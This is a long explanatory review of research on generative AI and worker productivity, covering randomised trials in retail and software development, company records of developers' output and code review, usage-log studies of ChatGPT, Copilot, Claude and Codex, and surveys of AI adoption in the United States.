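An online retailer's sales are a harder test than the speed of its staff because they depend on what customers do. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials that a large cross-border shopping site ran in 2023 and 2024. The biggest gain, a 16.3 per cent rise in sales, came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, but customers in the comparison group received an automatic message that no help was available. The chatbot did about as well as human agents. A chatbot that could pass customers on to a person brought in 11.5 per cent more sales than human agents alone, though that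 estimate is less certain.

Where the site already had a working system, the gains were smaller. Better translation of search queries raised sales by 2.9 per cent, and adding product descriptions raised them by 2.1 per cent. Personalised marketing messages had no clear effect on sales, and AI-written titles for Google advertisements drew fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, so customers do not seem to have regretted the extra purchases. Fang and colleagues put the total benefit at about $5 per customer a year. Some of that may be sales taken from other shops, which would benefit the economy less than the retailer.

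For five months, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit. But according to aleximas, businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while weak ones did 8 to 10 per cent worse.

### Who gains most

In customer support, writing and consulting, the weakest performers gained most. Among the consultants, the lower half improved by about 43 per cent and the upper half by 17 per cent. Most of these cases have a simple explanation. If the model's draft is good enough to send, anyone who sends it reaches roughly the same standard, so the people who started furthest below that standard gain most. This also explains why the strong law students' drafts got worse, since they replaced their own work with something closer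 to average.

Kenyan shopkeepers had to decide which of the AI's advice suited their business rather than simply submit its draft, and the owners who were already good at such decisions benefited. Cruces and colleagues mention a university debating competition where the stronger debaters also gained more from AI. In Rinehart's summary, AI narrows skill gaps on tasks within a model's abilities and can widen them at the edge of those abilities. Novices therefore gain most when the model can do the task itself, which should become true of more tasks as models improve.

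### How broad the usefulness is

| Work | Model | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks (Schwarcz and colleagues) | o1-preview, Vincent AI | productivity | +50 to 130% on five of six tasks |
| Professional writing (Noy and Zhang) | ChatGPT, 2023 | time taken | −40% |
| Court review (Worledge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | time per requirement | −26% |
| Consulting (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | GPT-4 | time taken | −25% |
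| Software support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | GPT-3 | problems solved per hour | +15% |
| Shop search and descriptions (Fang and colleagues) | models of 2023–24 | sales | +2 to 3% |
| Retail support (Ni and colleagues) | Qwen, 2024 | length of chat | −1% |
| Kenyan small businesses (Otis and colleagues) | GPT-4 | revenue and profit | none on average |

The percentages measure different things, so they can be ranked only roughly, but the effects are largest where researchers timed a single assignment and smallest where they measured a business's results. The choice of what to measure seems to explain as much of the variation as the kind of work does. Sales and profits depend on many things, and even a perfect reply to a customer changes only one of them.

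In these experiments, language models also helped with writing that is hard to check, such as persuasive letters and proposals for new products. Ease of checking seems to matter more for whether the tool does harm than for whether it helps. Students reviewing court cases could compare each recommendation with the quoted passage, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, whereas the consultants had no such passage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

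However, nearly all the work in these trials consists of reading and writing. That covers a large part of office work, but the trials provide no evidence about roofing or nursing, and little about managing people. Trials of other kinds of AI can't fill the gap. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI reduced the number of breast scan readings radiologists had to do by 44 per cent, but that system analyses images and is not a language model.

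Even within office work, the choice of tasks probably makes the models look more useful than they are. The retailer's managers chose the uses they thought most promising, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that most randomised trials use simple tasks in artificial settings. Participants often received training that many employees never get. Companies also have little reason to invite researchers to write up a failure, and several of these papers have authors who worked for the firm concerned or advised it. The Kenyan result and the finding of useless summaries were published, so publication bias cannot fully explain the published gains, but it is a reason to treat their average as too high for a typical workplace.

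The models' age biases the results in the other direction. The customer-support study tested technology from 2020, and Midwest Frontier AI points out that even the Minnesota trial, published in April 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already replaced. Apart from some of the retailer's systems, the tools only offered text to a person who stayed in charge of the work, so the trials provide very little evidence about agents that carry out a whole task.

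Most of the trials were also too short to show whether workers did anything valuable with the time they saved. Rinehart describes a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which people who used an AI tool spent 31 per cent less time on e-mail but the same amount of time in meetings. In Los Angeles, 30,000 requests at four minutes each come to only 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. An assistant that prevented some of the wrongful judgments would be worth far more to the debtors than the hours it saved the court, but measuring cases handled per hour would not capture that benefit.

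## Evidence from software development

Researchers can often trace what programmers did with the time they saved, because software development leaves a dated record of almost every step. A team keeps its code in a *repository*, a shared store that logs each change. Programmers save their work there in small bundles called *commits*. When a piece of work is ready, the programmer opens a *pull request* for colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main version. The team periodically packages the code as a *release* that people can install. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the dominant site for repositories.

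Programming also suits language models unusually well. Code is text that follows strict rules, models have learned from a great deal of it, and automatic tests let an agent correct many of its own mistakes. The team can usually undo a bad change that the tests miss. The buyers are programmers, who can install a tool in minutes and judge whether it works.

Programmers took to the tools quickly. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* puts AI's share of new American code at 5 per cent in 2022 and about 29 per cent by early 2025. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had signed more than 5 per cent of public commits on GitHub. The true share is probably higher, since many developers submit an agent's work under their own names.

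### The first trials

In an early experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed, built a simple web server 56 per cent faster than programmers without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles code in the model's training data.

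Three company trials came closer to ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a similar assistant to a random selection of their developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026) and found that those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more, much like the novices in customer support.

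These trials counted finished pieces of code, a number that can rise without more work getting done. Developers may split the same work into more pull requests, and AI may write longer code than necessary.

### Slower, but feeling faster

Becker and colleagues, who work at METR, designed a trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did chance decide, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and calculated

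change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The raw average times differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the 19 per cent figure adjusts for this. Taking 19 per cent longer means finishing about 16 per cent less work per hour, not 19 per cent less, as some writers report.

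The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. On a task that takes two hours by hand, they typically needed 2 hours 23 minutes with AI but thought they had needed 1 hour 36 minutes. Outside experts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. Judging AI's effect on a task is harder, because it means comparing the task with a version that nobody did. Some developers also found work with AI less tiring, which might make it feel faster, though METR's evidence on this was unclear.

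Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, as one would expect if the AI lacked knowledge they already had. Becker and colleagues said that developers new to a project, or starting one from scratch, might well benefit.

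### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results from more than 800 tasks in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out AI having no effect.

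METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably put off others. One developer from the first trial felt torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the total time, but if the developer holds back the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment measures no saving.

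Agents also made time harder to record, since developers would start another task while an agent worked on the first. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before and that its estimates were too low, but it could not say by how much. It is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, using fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Fixed tasks would be less realistic, and even fewer enthusiasts would join a study that might require them to give up AI for every task.

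People now misquote both trials. Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* of posts that present the second as proof of an 18 per cent boost. More often, people quote the first as if it described today's tools. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), a Chinese news item, reported the 19 per cent slowdown in July 2026, five months after METR's update. One of the first trial's 16 developers had warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models needed far less guidance and that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. People probably still cite the figure because it is surprising, comes from a randomised trial by an organisation that sells no coding tools, and has no reliable successor.

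The trial's evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them has held up better. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

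### A company that ordered twice as much code

Randomised trials are hard to run, so the best recent evidence comes from company records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

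The order itself had little effect. Output rose when individual developers started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers analysed this as a staggered rollout, like the one in customer support, though here the developers chose when to start. They estimated that starting to use AI raised output by about 12 per cent, and that the gain had reached 46 per cent by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so it might reflect better models, AI review tools or something unrelated. AI's full effect was therefore to multiply output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter methods gave an average gain from adoption of only 14 to 18 per cent, though they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

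He and colleagues found little sign that developers gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas it would have shrunk if they had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. A disproportionate share of the extra work was new features and bug fixes.

The gains varied widely between repositories and developers. In repositories that the company had created since 2022, AI raised output by 44 per cent. In older ones the estimated gain was 12 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, mature projects. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though more productive developers may simply use AI more. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month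 between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost of tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company set no limit on this spending and was keen on AI from the start, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

It is less clear whether better models or more practice drove the growth. He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than their coworkers after each new model came out. But by then few coworkers worked without AI, so the comparison is weak. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out. Their gains held steady for months and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model mattered more than practice.

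Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not mean staff did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa still calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. That assumption is doubtful because agents tend to write longer code than people do.

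### The queue for review

The extra code also has to be reviewed. At the company that ordered the doubling, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company managed this mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. Pull requests written with AI still took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging.

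The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a change is reversed only when somebody notices a fault, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of whether code that works today will be hard to maintain next year. Data from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites records from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster.

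Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined whether the extra code led to more finished work. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026, including data from teams' task-tracking systems. After a firm adopted agents, its developers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and opened 23 per cent more pull requests, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The tasks do not seem to have become larger, and employment did not change significantly.

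These gains are much smaller than the doubling at He and colleagues' company, partly because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including people who barely used the agents. Their study therefore better reflects a typical firm, while He and colleagues' result is more useful for judging what heavy use can achieve.

### From code to customers

Demirer and colleagues followed the gain further, using records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They distinguished autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return a finished pull request. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

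| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three kinds added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,600% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The first rows partly reflect AI's wordiness. The percentages also average each developer's own change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. This helps explain why the increases are so much larger than Chen and Stratton's. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period. To check, the researchers looked at people who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found their commits were 23 per cent higher in the long run. Even if timing caused all of that increase,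 it would explain only a small part of the 109 per cent for interactive agents.

The gain shrinks at almost every stage because people still have to review, combine and test what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. By their formula, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 per cent if people put in no more effort there. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised the number of pull requests by 72 per cent but commits by only 34 per cent. As agents take over later stages, less of the gain should be lost.

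The researchers then checked whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store where the researchers could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

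Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find among so many, and these data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store. A tool that reconciles a warehouse's stock overnight, for example, can be worth a great deal to the company that built it. The evidence is therefore strong that AI has not yet given consumers many more apps they want, but weak on what it has done for businesses.

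### What programmers learn

People need to understand code to review what AI writes, and *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) suggests that relying on AI may make this harder to learn. In the trial, 52 developers completed two short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17 per cent lower, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

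The results varied with how people used the assistant. Developers who had it do everything finished in about 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. Each group had only a handful of people, who chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked more questions.

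Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to treating the trial as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study. Nobody has yet followed junior developers for years to see whether they become competent reviewers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the question is hard to settle. Trials can measure learning but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but do not show what they learn. The danger is plausible, and a firm that saves time by letting beginners delegate everything might not notice that they haven't learned to review code until its experienced reviewers leave.

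### How far the findings apply elsewhere

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. Few other professionals can check their work as easily as programmers can. A programmer can find a bug in seconds by running tests, but a lawyer may learn that a contract has a bad clause only when somebody sues. Most professionals also cannot undo a mistake as easily as a programmer can reverse a commit. Gains at the first stage will probably be smaller in most other work, at least until somebody finds equally good ways of checking it.

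Later stages probably delay work in other fields too. A consultant's report, for example, still needs a client with time to read it. But the stages differ between fields, so the ratio between commits and releases is not a reliable guide to how much of a saving in legal drafting will reach clients. A field with few approvals might lose much less of the saving.

Evidence on which developers gain most is mixed. Less experienced developers gained more in the company trials, but the Complexity Science Hub reports that productivity gains from AI went to experienced developers, and He and colleagues found no clear difference by seniority. METR's trial, in which 16 developers worked on large projects they already knew, suggests that knowledge of the particular job may matter more than general experience. Similarly, an accountant who has handled one client's books for ten years may gain less from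 a model than a colleague who is new to them.

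## Records of what people use the models for

Programmers are a small part of the workforce, so the software evidence doesn't show how many other kinds of work language models help with. The companies that run the models store what customers type, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published studies of these records. The studies cover far more people than any trial and show what people use the models for when no researcher has picked the task.

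### How to sort messages without reading them

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users by July 2025. To protect privacy, they never looked at a message. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and picked one message from each.
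2. A program removed names and other personal details.
3. A small language model read the message, along with up to ten earlier ones for context, and answered fixed questions about it, such as whether it was likely to be part of paid work.
4. The researchers saw only the answers.

The model needs the earlier messages because a request such as "10 more" is unclear without them. The instructions also told the model, as examples, that rewriting a complaint to the personnel department counts as work and asking whether ice reduces pimples does not. Microsoft and Anthropic use similar methods. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the use of Claude as its Economic Index. For the January 2026 report, it asked Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026).

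The model has to guess a person's purpose from the words alone. Someone who asks about a tax deduction may be an accountant with a client or a taxpayer at the kitchen table. Researchers therefore compare the model's labels with people's labels on a small sample, often using a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the model and a person agree on 90 messages in 100, and guessing would have produced 50 agreements, kappa is 0.8. A later study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found a kappa of 0.82 for whether a conversation was work, coursework or personal, but only 0.55 for what the user wanted from the model. The split between work and private use is therefore fairly reliable, but finer distinctions are much less reliable.

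Chatterji and colleagues checked their labels against public conversations because they could not read private ones. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public collections overrepresent casual use, so a classifier that does well on them may do worse on a lawyer's questions.

Labelling errors also make rare uses look more common. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages concern contracts, and the model labelling them finds all 100 but also wrongly labels 1 per cent of the rest as being about contracts. It then reports 199 such messages, nearly twice the true number. The same kind of error can make an activity appear in the results when no message concerned it. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant for office workers, dropped every activity that made up less than 0.05 per cent of use.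 This removes many false entries and probably some real but rare ones.

### Work, writing, code and advice

The newest Economic Index, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers Claude's chat service and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. The table compares it with the studies of ChatGPT and Copilot.

| | ChatGPT consumer plans (Chatterji and colleagues) | Copilot Chat (Counts and colleagues) | Claude chat and Cowork (Anthropic) |
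|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 to mid-2025 | February 2026 | spring 2026 |
| Work and private use | 27% work, 73% other | 82–89% work, about 10% private | about 35% private on weekdays, nearly 50% at weekends; the rest is work or coursework |
| Coding | 4% | 5–9% in three industries | about a sixth, with other technical work |
| Writing | 24%; 40% of work messages | about a quarter for editing text alone | about a third |
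| Advice or search | 53% | over 30% for seeking information | about a third for explanations and guidance |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The first two classify a single message from each conversation, while Anthropic's classifies the main thing Claude produced. Each company also created its own categories.

Even so, writing and getting information or advice are the most common uses everywhere. Much of the writing is modest in scope, since about two thirds of the writing requests to ChatGPT are to edit, translate or summarise text the user supplied. People in very different jobs also use the models for similar things. Chatterji and colleagues found that getting information and making decisions were among the five most common activities in nearly every occupation. About 81 per cent of work messages fell into two broad groups, one for handling information and the other for decisions,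 advice and ideas.

The differences in coding reflect who the customers are and which product they use. Technical help fell from 12 to about 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to specialised tools. Counts and colleagues suspect that the same shift explains a decline in Copilot's programming requests. The Claude column leaves out Claude Code. The chat records therefore understate how much people use language models for programming.

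Private use of ChatGPT grew faster than work use between June 2024 and June 2025. Work messages fell from 47 per cent of the total to 27 per cent, but their number still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. In about a tenth of all messages, users ask for tutoring or teaching. A free algebra lesson is valuable to the pupil, so counting only work uses would miss part of the models' value.

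### Inside organisations

The largest study of workplace use covers ChatGPT Enterprise, which organisations buy for their staff. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked the product's usage records to employees' job titles. All five authors are OpenAI staff or academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. The worker sample covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, six months after each organisation signed up. The results on tasks cover only 973 organisations and 8.7 million messages, because the task classifier started in October 2025.

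ChatGPT Enterprise generated about seven times as much text in March 2026 as in June 2025. OpenAI counts this text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The count rises when answers get longer as well as when people do more work with the model. Organisations that had joined by June 2025 generated about four times as much text by the following March. If the total rose from 1 to 7, theirs rose from 1 to 4, which is about half of the growth. Their staff evidently kept using the model after the novelty wore off.

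In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documents or technical writing, and nearly half for help with digital technology. Large shares also drafted messages, looked up facts, did market research, or asked about law or finance. Messages are concentrated in fewer uses, with writing and technical help making up much of the total. Many users ask legal and financial questions, but these account for few messages. Industries also differ less when compared by messages than by users. Bank staff are much more likely than factory staff to ask about finance at least once, but both send most of their messages about the same few things.

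Users come from all over the organisation. At the average customer, engineers and other technical staff make up about 11 per cent of weekly users, executives 9 per cent, and finance and marketing about 5 per cent each. The researchers don't know how many people the firms employ in each job, so they cannot say whether an engineer is more likely to use ChatGPT than an accountant. Employees early in their careers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

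The customers are also unusually large. Among listed American companies, the median customer had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for the median non-customer. The customers that used ChatGPT most heavily had higher market values per employee. The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the difference, and successful firms may be quicker to buy new tools.

### From chat to agents

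Records of agent use show a much more uneven pattern. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. They too work for OpenAI or did so as paid contractors. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The table shows Codex's share of OpenAI's use in the four weeks to 11 June.

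| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Individual customers | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' staff | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

In organisations, the 17.3 per cent of users who tried Codex generated at least 63.3 per cent of the text, at least eight times as much per person as other users.

Averages can hide how concentrated use is among a few heavy users. Suppose one engineer generates 100 pages with ChatGPT and another generates 900 pages with Codex. Codex's share for the average engineer is 50 per cent, but its share of all the pages is 90 per cent. Among engineers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex's average share was 26.8 per cent and its share of the total was 88.3 per cent. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9 and 17.6 per cent, so few of them had started to use agents, but those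 few used them heavily.

The shift may have been very recent. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that ordinary chat still produced the vast majority of ChatGPT Enterprise's text up to March 2026. Johnston and colleagues' June figure also includes customers on a different business plan, so the gap between the studies is only a rough measure of the change over those three months.

People are also giving agents larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6 per cent. A language model estimated those times from the text of the requests, and the figures include requests whether or not Codex completed them.

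The companies that build the agents use them far more intensively than their customers do. About two thirds of organisational users never ran two Codex agents at once during the week studied, while 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's users ran five or more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio is a poor measure of output, because an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's work. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so the queue for review that slowed software teams can evidently form in other office work too. These two firms have the keenest staff and the easiest access to the models, so their use of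 agents may show where other firms are heading but is poor evidence of current use elsewhere.

### Broad by one measure, narrow by another

How broad use looks depends on what one counts. Imagine a company with ten people in each of ten occupations, and 20 tasks in each occupation. In nine of the occupations, staff use a chatbot only to tidy e-mails and look things up, and each person generates 50,000 tokens a month. Programmers, the tenth occupation, use agents for 12 of their 20 tasks and generate 10 million tokens each a month.

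| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with any use | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Tasks touched | (9 × 2 + 12) of 200 | 15% |
| Programmers' share of tokens | 100 million of 104.5 million | 96% |

People in every occupation at the company use AI, but programmers, who make up a tenth of the staff, use 96 per cent of the tokens. They would also account for 96 per cent of the bill if every token cost the same. Prices vary between models and plans, so finding out what customers pay requires financial records.

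The Copilot data show the same effect. Counts and colleagues found 35 of O\*NET's 37 broad work activities in people's conversations. On the finer list, 169 of 332 activities passed their threshold, and the 25 most common made up about two thirds of what users were trying to do. Handling objects and general physical activity, which account for 23 per cent of all American work, hardly appeared. The missing activities made up about 57 per cent of work in manufacturing, 47 per cent in consulting and 37 per cent in banking.

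Official task lists can also make the models look less widely useful than they are. The lists include editing documents for few jobs, though most office workers do it every day. A sales manager who uses Copilot to improve a proposal may therefore be getting help with a task that isn't on the list for that job.

People have been using Claude for a wider range of tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Anthropic's data that the ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent of use in February 2026, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. But tasks from computing and mathematical occupations still account for roughly 30 per cent of use, according to Anthropic's June report, while those occupations make up 4 per cent of American employment.

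Counting tokens gives the most weight to long jobs. A typical conversation about building an app uses more than three times the median number of tokens, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median, so one app counts as much as 15 explanations. Anthropic found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But the link between pay and token use is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about a dangerous mix of medicines may be worth more than a long program, even though it uses fewer tokens.

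Of these measures, the share of tasks that people use the models for best shows how broadly they are used. Counting every occupation with any use is too generous, since a roofer who once asked a chatbot to polish a quote would put roofing on the list. Token shares are more useful for judging how much the companies' income depends on a few trades. By the share of tasks, people already use the models for a wide range of office work, but not in a large part of the economy.

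### What the records miss

Each study covers one company's customers, and often only some of them. The consumer ChatGPT study leaves out workplace accounts and people who opted out of having their messages used for training. The Copilot study covers the chat window but not commands given directly inside a document or e-mail. An employee who uses Copilot at the office and Claude at home looks like a lighter user in each record than they are. People who use none of the products don't appear in any of the records, so only surveys can show how many workers have tried AI and found it useless.

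Outsiders cannot easily check the results because the companies hold the data and usually choose the questions. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude and analysed the results, but Anthropic's staff collected the data.

Heavy use can also be a misleading sign of usefulness, because the records show requests rather than results. A lawyer who sends twenty messages because the model keeps misreading a clause looks like a heavier user than one who gets a sound draft on the first attempt.

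## Surveys of adoption and time saved

To find out how many people and firms use AI at all, researchers must survey non-users too, as statistical agencies, central banks and universities now do regularly. Their figures for the United States in the last months of 2025 ranged from about 10 to 78 per cent. These figures can all be right because the researchers counted different things.

### One town, three adoption rates

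In a hypothetical town, nine shops employ ten people each and a hospital employs 210. Only the hospital uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Counting employers gives an adoption rate of 10 per cent, because one employer in ten uses AI. Weighting employers by their staff gives 70 per cent, because 210 of the town's 300 workers have an employer that uses AI. Asking the workers whether they use it gives 23 per cent, because 70 of the 300 do.

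The measured rate of AI adoption in the US is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees, because the largest firms use AI the most. Allen (2026) reports in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that 95 per cent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, and that these firms employ only 27 per cent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms and employ 56 per cent of workers.

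Allen compares three surveys, one of businesses by the Census Bureau, one of workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and one of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the Bureau's figure that weights firms by number of employees.

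| Respondents | What counted as use | Weighting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, autumn 2025 | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | every firm equal | about 10% |
| Businesses, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | every firm equal | 18% |
| Businesses, November 2025 to January 2026 | the same | by staff | 32% |
| Workers, November 2025 | generative AI for their job | every worker equal | 41% |
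| Executives, November 2025 | text from language models | by staff | 54% |
| Executives, November 2025 | any of seven kinds of AI | by staff | 78% |

The mix of firm sizes seems to explain only part of the gap between the Atlanta figure of 78 per cent and the Census figure of 18 per cent, though Allen thinks it is probably the main reason. Weighting by staff raises the Census rate only to 32 per cent. Even among firms with 250 or more staff, the rate in May was 37 per cent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so no mix of sizes could bring the Census rate close to the Atlanta figure.

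Question wording probably explains much of the remaining difference between the surveys. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list that includes robotics, self-driving vehicles and "other", and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any one of them. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about the past two weeks, and about a tenth of its respondents don't know the answer. Allen adds that executives may now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

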